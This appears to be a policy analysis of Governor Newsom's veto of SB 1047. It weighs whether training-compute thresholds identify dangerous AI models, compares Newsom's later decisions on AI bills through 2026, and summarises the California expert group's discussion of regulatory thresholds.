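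Reinforcement learning and run-time computation produced large gains. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. With majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers to each question, it scored 86.7 percent. Voting needs no further training, so it doesn't add to a model's training compute.

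DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models that other companies had already trained. One of these, with 32 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics tasks. Epoch AI's figures imply that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens. If the distilled model was trained on the same amount of data, each pass through it would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or one eighty-thousandth of SB 1047's main threshold. The smaller model's original training, done by another company, took far more operations than that.

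R1 shows that a model could be near the frontier in early 2025 and still fall far below SB 1047's threshold. It is weaker evidence for Newsom's claim about danger, because mathematics and coding tests do not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so o1 may also have been under 10^26 operations. If R1 was no more dangerous than the already tested models that Wiener had cited in defence of the threshold, excluding it from the bill would have been right. The threshold would become a problem later, when the same reductions in compute allowed dangerous models to fall below it.

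### When the smaller model is the better one

A clearer case came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier model in the series had probably used more than the one before it. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding.

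Epoch attributes this to developers finding a better use for their compute. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times more on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, than on post-training, which is all the training that follows. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, the new methods reduce a model's pre-training cost from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

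Under SB 1047, the $202 million model would have met the cost condition, but the equally capable $22 million model would not have. Epoch's numbers are rough illustrations, and it does not claim that GPT-5 cost $22 million. The larger model, GPT-4.5, may not have led even when it was new. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

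This change came faster than Heim and Koessler had expected, and Hooker was closer to right about its speed. A tenfold saving would use up the whole safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested, and the methods behind it appeared within months of their paper.

Her larger doubt, about whether compute would continue to matter, has less support. Epoch AI argued that the saving came from expanding post-training, which had been a very small stage of training. Once post-training takes up a large share of training compute, developers can expand it further only by using much more compute in total, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would return to using more. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly wrote that if two models get the same amount of run-time computation, the one with more training compute tends to do better.

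Size-based rules still have difficulty accounting for run-time computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that people could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it by letting it compute for longer. But a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time computation. If the threshold also counted run-time computation, the total would depend on how people used the model, which its developer cannot know while training it. The paper suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one for some systems.

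*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats these concerns and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, far below SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### What a lag of a few months means for a fixed threshold

The first developer of a dangerous ability might control it for as long as open models take to catch up with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

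In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, so open models do not seem to have been catching up.

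The lag is longer in computer hacking, which is closer to the harms SB 1047 addressed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had in the spring.

These figures depend on how one measures the lag. For each open model, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured how long before its release a closed model had first matched its score. By this method GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it equalled GPT-5.4. But the best closed model had by then reached 60 points on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public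 tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, a four-month lag could be closer to eight.

Any of these figures would be a problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is the first that can give real help with an attack on a power grid. The law covers its developer, which discovers the ability in testing and restricts access. Six months later another company, using better methods, reaches the same level with 4 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. The law does not apply to the second company, and nobody can recall the copies.

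In this example, the threshold would still have given the state and the grid's operators six months to repair weaknesses, but it would not have stopped the ability from spreading. Epoch AI came to a similar view in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. After looking at open models small enough to run on a personal computer, it expected any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

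Open models are not necessarily small, however, and some may have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and Epoch says in *Estimation*, a guide to its database, that it is challenging to work out from other information. So the lag measures how soon an ability spreads, and only indirectly how little compute is needed to reproduce it.

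How smaller developers catch up also matters for Newsom's claim. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a company with little compute can keep up with richer rivals: improve its algorithms and data faster than they do, copy their innovations, or train on the output of their models. The last two work only if a richer company has gone first. A law that covers the largest developers would therefore often apply to the first model with a dangerous ability, but not to smaller developers' models that gain it later.

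A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25. Many of the 81 will be ordinary products by then, so the threshold would be too broad, yet it would still miss capable small models. Lowering it would cover those models but also many more companies, while raising it would exempt some companies but miss more capable models.

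Regulators can ease the problem by revising the threshold often and testing the models it covers, both of which Arnold and Bernardo recommended. They mistakenly wrote that the final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation. That restriction applied to the bill's cost condition but not to its compute thresholds.

Newsom was right that general-purpose models below the threshold could come to match those above it, perhaps in less than a year. His further suggestion that the smaller models might be more dangerous is less well supported. GPT-5 shows that a model trained with less compute can be more capable, but it came from one of the richest developers in the world.

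### Specialised scientific models

Newsom wrote of small, specialised models, and compute is a much weaker guide to how dangerous specialised models are. Scientists use AI models trained on biological data to predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones. Other models work with chemical compounds. The research is mostly beneficial, but some of the same abilities could in principle help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

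President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since rescinded, had already tried to cover some of these models with a size-based rule. Its general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 matched, but it set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the sequences of genes and proteins. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for such models.

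At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company that spent $5 million training a model on genetic sequences would get about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is far below SB 1047's threshold but about 70 times the order's threshold for biology. Newsom's objection was therefore sound for the bill as written, but the gap in coverage came from the numbers the bill used. A lower threshold for biological models, with a lower cost condition to match, would have closed much of it.

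It is harder to say whether such a threshold would pick out the dangerous models. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds for general-purpose models but were unsure about this one. They distinguished narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, from language models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as ESM3. A threshold might suit the language models, although researchers had published little on whether scaling laws hold for them. The narrow tools depend more on data quality and generally take about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. At the same prices, 10^23 operations would cost only about $70,000, so a low threshold could cover many university laboratories.

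Hooker noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the order's lower threshold by a factor of six, and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were clearly riskier than earlier ones, and concluded that the threshold might be too low.

The word "primarily" also left a loophole, since a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and face only the general threshold. Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific texts, could work with biological sequences but probably did not count as a biological model. A tool trained mainly on chemical structures would presumably have fallen outside the biological category for a similar reason. Mistakes in the order's coverage placed little burden on companies, because it mainly required reports. SB 1047's audits and shutdown plans would have been a much heavier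 burden for a laboratory with a harmless protein model.

The scientific models are Newsom's best example, because they show that a model can have a worrying ability with a tiny fraction of the compute. They do not show that such models are already as dangerous as the largest general ones. A specialised tool usually needs a user who understands the science, whereas a general-purpose model can explain things to a beginner. The two may also be more dangerous together, because a general model that could operate a design tool might let people without that expertise use it. Hooker argued that risk belongs to whole systems more than to single models. A threshold applied to each model separately would not account for this combined risk.

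### Hiring, credit and medicine

Newsom's other complaint was about AI that makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and training compute is nearly irrelevant for these uses. Suppose a bank uses a formula with 50 weights, fitted to the records of ten million past borrowers, to decide who gets a loan. Going through the records a hundred times would take about 3 × 10^11 operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in minutes at most. If the past decisions were biased against some group, the formula could repeat that bias in every application the bank receives. A model trained with a trillion times as much compute might treat applicants better or worse, and a regulator could not tell which from its size.

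Scaling laws do not help here because more ability does not mean more harm in the way it might with weapons. Heim and Koessler point out that a more capable model tends to make fewer mistakes, but people also rely on it more widely, so each mistake can affect more of them. They say there is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger. A count of operations does not measure either effect. It also leaves out other factors that affect the outcome in a hospital, such as whether a doctor checks the model's advice and whether the patients resemble the people in its training data.

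Larger models are more likely to memorise rare items from their training data, which could include personal details, and they tend to produce more toxic text. But as Hooker observes, these effects already appear in models far smaller than any that the thresholds cover, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is too high to deal with them.

Defenders of compute thresholds agree with Newsom on this point. Heim and Koessler wrote that lawmakers should address discrimination in education, hiring and public services through rules for those applications, and privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models. Arnold and Bernardo said that policies on algorithmic discrimination concern different systems and companies than policies on cyberattacks. From a regulator's perspective, a health insurer has little in common with a company training a frontier model, even when the insurer's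 software runs on that company's model.

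## Did the veto call for a law covering more kinds of harm?

Because Newsom criticised SB 1047 partly for ignoring critical decisions and sensitive data, some readers took his letter as a request for a broader kind of law. Covington & Burling, a law firm, saw in it an echo of Colorado's SB 205, the law against algorithmic discrimination. But Newsom never asked for such a law outright, and his letter is compatible with at least three different aims:

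- On the broader-harms reading, Newsom wanted the law to reach harms short of catastrophe, through use-based rules. He should then have signed most later bills on critical decisions and sensitive data, including ambitious ones.
- On the better-trigger reading, he wanted to prevent the same catastrophes as SB 1047 but to select models by something other than size. He should then have supported a later catastrophe bill with a different trigger. His decisions on hiring or privacy bills would be mostly beside the point.
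- On the lighter-rules reading, he mainly wanted to spare AI companies from heavy duties, and the argument about size served that end. He should then have resisted burdensome bills whatever their trigger, and signed the ones that asked little.

Newsom could have had more than one of these aims. But each would lead him to make different decisions on AI bills, and he kept making such decisions for two more years after the veto.

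### The evidence in the letter

The main evidence that Newsom wanted a law covering more kinds of harm is the veto letter's sentence about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. He also began the letter by listing current dangers on which the Legislature had sent him bills, including deepfakes, risks to online privacy and workforce disruptions. Near the end, he praised the dozen or more bills he had signed in the previous 30 days for regulating "specific, known risks".

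That praise also counts against reading the veto as a call for a law covering more kinds of harm. If California was already passing separate laws on deepfakes, privacy and medical claims, SB 1047 did not need to cover them too. Newsom did not ask the Legislature to add those harms to the bill or to write a general law on critical decisions. He seems to have liked that each of those laws dealt with one problem.

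His concessions fit more closely with the reading that he wanted a better trigger, not a law covering more kinds of harm. He called for safety protocols while discussing the danger of a major catastrophe. His warning about small models also supports this reading, because it implies that the bill targeted the right dangers but covered too few models. Someone worried mainly about biased hiring tools would not have needed to say that small models might be "equally or even more dangerous".

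Passages throughout the letter suggest that Newsom wanted lighter rules. Near the start, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He later warned that the bill might curtail innovation, and he closed by saying that the state had to protect people without "unnecessarily thwarting" what the technology could do for them. These passages are weak evidence, because almost any governor of California would include similar ones in a letter about AI. His public remarks twelve days earlier are stronger evidence.

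### What Newsom said at Dreamforce

On 17 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited his decision, Newsom appeared with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." According to Fortune, he also said that his administration had spent a couple of years looking for regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", and that SB 1047 made this difficult because of its possible "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

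These remarks are about how the bill might affect the people who build AI. In the passages the two outlets quoted, Newsom did not mention small models, sensitive data or critical decisions, all of which he raised in his letter. His fear for open source also has little to do with how a law selects models. A bill that selected them differently could have discouraged developers from publishing their weights just as much, if it held them responsible for what other people did with the copies.

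The same appearance gives some support to the better-trigger reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes Newsom as wanting to maintain California's dominance while feeling a "deep sense of responsibility" to address "some of those more extreme concerns". He said that even the strongest promoters of AI had such concerns. He probably meant catastrophes, since few people would call a biased hiring tool an extreme concern.

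As background on Newsom's ties to the industry, the article also reports that Benioff is the godfather of his oldest child, and quotes Gonzalez, who represents the state's labour unions, complaining that the governor's "favorite word is 'innovation.'" Neither detail does much to explain this veto. Newsom also had reason to stress innovation to a technology audience and public safety when writing to the senators who had passed the bill, so his remarks on stage were not necessarily franker than his letter.

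### The bills of 2024

Newsom's decisions on other AI bills are better evidence of his position than his words, because the decisions had consequences. The official list issued on the day of the veto has 17 signed bills, although the law firm ArentFox Schiff counts 18 in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*. Many of them deal with deepfakes or with digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. AB 2602, for example, requires a contract for an actor's digital replica to include a reasonably specific description of how the studio intends to use it.

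Only a few of the bills relate to the gaps Newsom found in SB 1047, including SB 1120 on health insurers' decisions, AB 1008 on personal data in AI systems and AB 3030 on clinical messages written by AI. Newsom also signed SB 1223, which added neural data (measurements of activity in a person's nervous system) to the sensitive information that California's privacy law protects. SB 1223 applies whether or not a company uses AI, so it is weaker evidence of his views on AI.

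None of these laws uses training compute to decide who must comply. An insurer that reviews claims with a simple scoring formula has the same duties under SB 1120 as one that uses a frontier model. This is consistent with reading the veto as a call for a law covering more kinds of harm.

But most of the laws are modest. AB 1008 clarified an existing law, and AB 3030 mainly requires a disclosure. SB 1120 goes furthest, because it bans replacing a health care provider's judgement. Someone who wanted to keep the burden on AI companies low could have signed all of them, particularly since the duties in SB 1120 and AB 3030 fall on insurers and clinics.

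AB 2930, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, would have been a harder test of Newsom's position, but it died in the Legislature in August 2024. It covered something close to what Newsom called "critical decision-making" a month later. It is impossible to know whether he would have signed it. But he did not suggest reviving it in his veto letter, which would have been an easy way to ask for the kind of law he faulted SB 1047 for not being.

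### SB 7 and the privacy agency's rules

The Legislature gave Newsom a clearer choice in 2025 with SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill covered automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people. It would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire a worker, and required them to tell workers and job applicants in writing that they used AI in employment decisions.

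On 13 October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated the use of AI in critical decisions regardless of model size. If his SB 1047 veto had been a call for a law covering more kinds of harm, he should have been glad to sign SB 7.

National Law Review reported that Newsom agreed with SB 7's author that employers' unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected that the bill imposed "overly broad restrictions", failed to address misuse directly, and placed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

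That last complaint closely resembles one he made a year earlier, when he wrote that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". Although SB 1047 applied by model size and SB 7 by use, Newsom thought both would burden people who were doing nothing dangerous. This makes it harder to see the size argument as the main reason for the 2024 veto, since a legislator who had followed the letter's advice and regulated "critical decision-making" would have faced much the same objection.

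In Newsom's defense, a use-based rule can be badly drafted, and someone who wants rules for critical decisions may still think that an employer should not have to send notices about a scheduling program. SB 7 would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments, many of which are not critical in any ordinary sense. His veto of SB 7 therefore does not prove that he opposed regulating AI at work, but it does show that he was willing to leave workers without a law whose purpose he accepted while he waited another year for a better bill.

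Newsom also argued that the state's privacy regulator was already dealing with some of these uses. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he called them "partially covered" by the rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency but did not say which ones he meant. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the agency's rules cover notice to employees and their rights to information about automated decisions and to opt out. In separate regulations, the state's Civil Rights Department strongly encourages employers to check such tools for bias.

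This argument is less persuasive because Newsom did not press the privacy agency for strong rules. In April 2025 he wrote to warn the agency that its draft could impose large costs and threaten California's lead in technology. The agency's board had already begun to cut the draft back, so his letter was not the only reason the final rules were narrower. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, while an earlier draft also covered tools that substantially help a person decide. An employer whose managers weigh the software's advice can therefore fall outside the rules. The privacy law behind them also exempts many small businesses.

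The California Chamber of Commerce, which had also opposed SB 1047, thanked Newsom for listening to the coalition against SB 7's "sweeping approach" (CalChamber, 2025). Newsom had therefore sided with the state's main business lobby against a size-based bill in 2024 and a use-based bill in 2025, as one would expect if he favored lighter rules.

### Chatbots for children

Newsom took a similar approach in October 2025 to bills on companion chatbots, which are programs that imitate a friend or partner in conversation. Some young people had harmed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. This harm is serious but was not one of the critical harms in SB 1047, so his decisions on these bills also help show whether he wanted to regulate more widely.

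Newsom signed SB 243, part of a package that added warnings about companion chatbots and required protocols for addressing suicide and self-harm. He said that without real guardrails, technology can "exploit, mislead, and endanger our kids" (Governor of California, 2025).

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, another bill by Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He supported the aim but thought the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a complete ban on these products for minors.

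SB 243 and AB 1064 dealt with the same harm and the same kind of product, so Newsom cannot have chosen between them because of their subject or what triggered them. They differed in how much they required of companies. SB 243 let companies offer chatbots to children if they took precautions, while AB 1064 might have forced some companies to withdraw theirs. This is the clearest comparison in his record, and it supports the view that he wanted lighter rules. His worry about a total ban was plausible, though, since no developer can easily guarantee what a chatbot will never say.

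### The bills of 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he signed most of the major privacy and AI bills sent to him in 2026. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that he had signed 22 of the 25 by the end of September, his last deadline for signing bills as governor.

On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. From July 2027 it will forbid employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. An employer that relies "primarily" on such an output must have a person check it against other information, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot confirm the output, the employer cannot use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system, and the worker can ask for a description of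 the personal data the system used. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the bill as the first of its kind in the country.

SB 947's main prohibition was also in SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) compares the two bills. SB 7 covered nearly every employment decision, from hiring to promotion, while SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. SB 7 protected independent contractors as well as employees. In most cases it required employers to give notice before using a system, whereas SB 947 requires notice only afterwards.

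These changes address Newsom's complaints that SB 7 was too broad and its notices unfocused, and he signed the bill once McNerney had narrowed both. In this case, at least, his veto message was a reliable guide to what he would accept.

Newsom's signing of SB 947 is also evidence that he didn't simply do what business wanted. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and criticised the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Newsom had said much the same about SB 7, but this time he disagreed with the chamber.

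He signed two other bills on AI at work that day. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data. SB 951 requires employers to say in their layoff notices when automation is the cause. "AI should expand opportunity — not come at the expense of workers and families," Newsom said, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. In his signing statement on AB 1883, however, he urged the Legislature to refine the law's scope, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*.

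Some of the 2026 laws are strict. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, and it lets a child who suffers actual harm sue. A year after vetoing AB 1064 because it might keep chatbots away from children, Newsom approved SB 867, which bans toys that contain companion chatbots. The lighter-rules reading does not explain the ban well, because banning one kind of product is a heavy restriction on the companies that make it, even if it does not affect anyone else.

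Two health care laws deal directly with critical decisions. AB 1979 stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. SB 503 requires developers as well as users of software that supports clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to find out which systems might produce biased results.

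Newsom also signed SB 1000, which removed a size-based exemption from California's AI Transparency Act. That act, which he had signed in 2024, applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. The number of users is a different measure from training compute, but the change fits his earlier point that a rule for the largest systems leaves out smaller ones that can do similar harm. He was not fully consistent about this, since AB 1609, also from 2026, regulates customer service chatbots only at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

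All three vetoes that National Law Review lists for 2026 concern sensitive data or health care. AB 1542 would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, such as precise location, health data or religious beliefs. Californians currently have to opt out to prevent this, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). SB 903 would have regulated AI in psychotherapy, and AB 2575 would have added duties for software that supports clinical decisions.

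Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for leaving out these same subjects, so the vetoes seem to count against the reading that he wanted a law covering more kinds of harm. They count against it less given the health care laws he signed in the same weeks. National Law Review does not give his reasons for the vetoes, so it is hard to tell whether he thought the bills were too broad, unnecessary or badly drafted.

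He also weakened one privacy protection. SB 690 ends private lawsuits over website tracking under one part of California's wiretapping law and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. Newsom said the change was a response to "vexatious" claims meant to extract settlements from small businesses. The law reflects the same concern about burdening ordinary companies that he had expressed in his vetoes, though it is not specifically about AI.

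Newsom vetoed three of the 25 major AI bills, or 12 percent, which is close to his rate for bills overall. According to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026), he signed 1,040 bills in 2026 and vetoed 120, or about 10 percent of the total. Over his eight years in office, he vetoed about 13 percent. The comparison is rough, because National Law Review chose which bills to call major and one more veto would have raised the AI figure to 16 percent. Still, these figures give no sign that he was especially hostile to AI bills in 2026.

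### The broad bill that never reached him

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would have best tested the reading that the veto called for a law covering more kinds of harm. CalMatters (2025) described it as requiring businesses and government agencies to alert people when automated systems help make important decisions about them. It covered decisions about apartment leases, school admissions, hiring, promotion and dismissal. The bill was a general one that regulated AI by its use in critical decisions, and it was the closest California had to Colorado's law.

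The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 to 16 in June 2025. Wiener voted for it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). He evidently saw no need to choose between rules for everyday decisions and rules for catastrophes. In September Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026, partly to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

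When AB 1018 came back in August 2026, it was much narrower. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by OCBC, an Orange County business group that opposed the bill, describes the amendments. Several of employers' duties now applied only if a decision went against the person. Bauer-Kahan had dropped the requirements for impact assessments and outside audits, and the bill no longer covered several uses in education. OCBC still objected to a new set of state rules and to the risk of lawsuits.

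The narrower bill also did not pass. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* shows it ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August, the day before the session ended, and records no vote. Newsom therefore left office without having to sign or veto a general bill on automated decisions.

### Which reading fits best

The table sets out the main bills. "Trigger" means whatever decides who has to comply.

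| Bill | Harm | Trigger | Outcome | Newsom's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 (2024) | Wrongly denied health claims | Use in reviewing claims | Signed | One of a group of bills on "specific, known risks" |
| AB 1008 (2024) | Misuse of personal data in AI systems | Kind of data | Signed | One of the same group |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Discrimination by automated tools | Use in important decisions | Died in the Legislature | None, as it never reached him |
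| SB 7 (2025) | Unfair treatment of workers | Use in employment decisions | Vetoed | "Overly broad restrictions"; partly covered by other rules |
| SB 243 (2025) | Self-harm and other harm to chatbot users | Kind of product | Signed | Technology can "endanger our kids" |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm to children from chatbots | Kind of product and age of user | Vetoed | Might lead to a total ban for minors |
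| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Unfair automated decisions | Use in important decisions | No final Senate vote | None, as it never reached him |
| SB 947 (2026) | Dismissal or discipline by AI alone | Use in firing and discipline | Signed | AI should not come "at the expense of workers" |
| AB 1883 (2026) | Intrusive monitoring of workers | Use in surveillance, and kind of data | Signed | The same, though he wanted the law refined |
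| AB 1542 (2026) | Sale of sensitive personal data | Kind of data | Vetoed | National Law Review gives none |
| SB 903 and AB 2575 (2026) | Harm to patients | Use in health care | Vetoed | National Law Review gives none |

The view that Newsom wanted lighter rules best fits his decisions up to the end of 2025. He signed the bills that required modest precautions and vetoed the ones that required more, regardless of what triggered the requirements. This view fits 2026 less well, because by then he was signing bans, audit requirements and a workplace law that the Chamber of Commerce opposed.

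In all three years Newsom preferred narrow laws. Each bill he signed covers a particular use, product or kind of data, and in both 2025 vetoes he objected that the bill was too broad. Narrow laws can still be strict, as they have been for makers of talking toys. But a governor who insists on narrow laws will reject most attempts to regulate AI in general, including a law that covers every critical decision.

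The broader-harms reading is right that Newsom wanted California to regulate harms other than catastrophes, and he approved several laws that do. But he wanted to address one problem at a time, and had started doing so before the veto. Nothing in his letter or his later record suggests that he would have signed SB 1047 if Wiener had added hiring, medicine and privacy to it, since that would have broadened a bill he had already called too broad.

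Bills about insurers and employers provide little evidence for or against the reading that Newsom wanted a better trigger for regulation. The main evidence for that reading is that he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, exactly one year after the veto. He could have let the subject drop, so signing the law suggests that he wasn't only trying to avoid it.

### What the record cannot show about motive

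According to the lighter-rules reading, Newsom tended to resist broad duties and used the argument about size as a cover for that resistance. His record can show only the first. He may have sincerely believed that size was a poor trigger for regulation and also worried about the industry, and he would then have written the same letter.

Wiener complained that the governor's office had not engaged with his office before the veto. Wiener was still accepting amendments then, so Newsom could have asked for a different trigger if that was mainly what he wanted. Bauer-Kahan's delay of AB 1018 a year later shows that a governor can take part in such talks before a bill reaches him. But Newsom may have stayed silent in 2024 because he was still undecided, as he presented himself at Dreamforce.

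Lawmakers also shape bills to avoid a veto, so the bills that reach a governor's desk are not a fair sample of what people proposed. McNerney rewrote the No Robo Bosses Act after Newsom had rejected it, so the version Newsom signed reflected both men's choices. The high rate of signing in 2026 may be partly due to legislators having learned what he would accept. Newsom may also have had considerable influence on AB 1018 without ever acting on it, which a list of signatures and vetoes would not show.

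Circumstances had also changed. On 29 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed the workplace laws, President Trump said that leading technology companies had agreed to police themselves under a voluntary accord. Newsom criticised him for not passing federal rules and told reporters, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership." He was in the last months of his term and would not rule out running for president in 2028. His greater willingness to regulate could have come from a change of mind about AI, events in Washington, or a wish to appeal to Democratic voters. It is weak evidence of what he was thinking in September 2024, when he had two more years to govern the state where most of the leading AI companies are based.

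## What did the governor's expert group recommend on which AI to regulate?

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California work out what rules the most capable AI models needed. In their final report, published on 17 June 2025, they agreed with him that a law should not use training compute alone to determine which models it covers. But they found that the measure he preferred, the actual risk a system poses, was still hard to use in a law.

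### The group and its mandate

The three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them to focus on frontier models and provide the kind of "trajectory analysis" that he had criticised SB 1047 for lacking. Separately, according to the Office of the Governor of California, academics would meet unions and companies to discuss AI at work, and the state's emergency services office would study threats to energy, water and communications networks.

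The co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models understood their task in the same way. In their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), they promised a review of research on what frontier models can do and what risks they carry. The draft came out on 18 March 2025, when the California Governor's Office invited public comment in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). People had three weeks to respond and sent more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each accounted for at least a quarter of them.

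The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not argue for or against any particular bill. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, however, the California Governor's Office (2025) said the law built on the group's recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of more than 20 outside experts who reviewed the draft report.

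The group left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres, and many specific ways people can misuse AI, explaining that it was following its understanding of Newsom's request. Some commenters asked for rules based on how AI is used, especially in fields where mistakes are most dangerous, but the group listed this among the topics outside its scope.

On the same day that Newsom faulted SB 1047 for not addressing critical decisions and sensitive data, he commissioned a study that was not meant to work out rules for either. This is another reason to doubt that he was calling for a law covering more kinds of harm when he vetoed the bill.

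By the time the final version appeared, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Newsom attacked the proposal and thanked the experts, but he did not commit to any of their recommendations.

### Four kinds of threshold

One chapter deals with scoping, or deciding whom a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle that an organisation's duties should be proportionate to the risk it creates. Legislatures often use thresholds to achieve this. Some thresholds spare small organisations, as when federal labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Others focus oversight on the organisations whose failure would do the most damage. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets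 more closely.

The group accepted that thresholds are imperfect. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold divides organisations sharply into those above it and those below. The group distinguished four kinds of threshold for AI and compared each with a rule from another field:

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with 10 or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping records of work injuries |
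| Cost | Cost of the computing used to build a model | Under the Clean Air Act, a plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in some industries, or 250 tons in others |
| Model | Score on a test of finding weaknesses in software | Accessible parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there |

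The Clean Air Act is an imperfect comparison for cost because a ton of pollutant is part of the harm the Act is meant to reduce, whereas training compute is only an input to a model that may or may not be harmful. A permit based on how much coal a plant burns would be a closer comparison.

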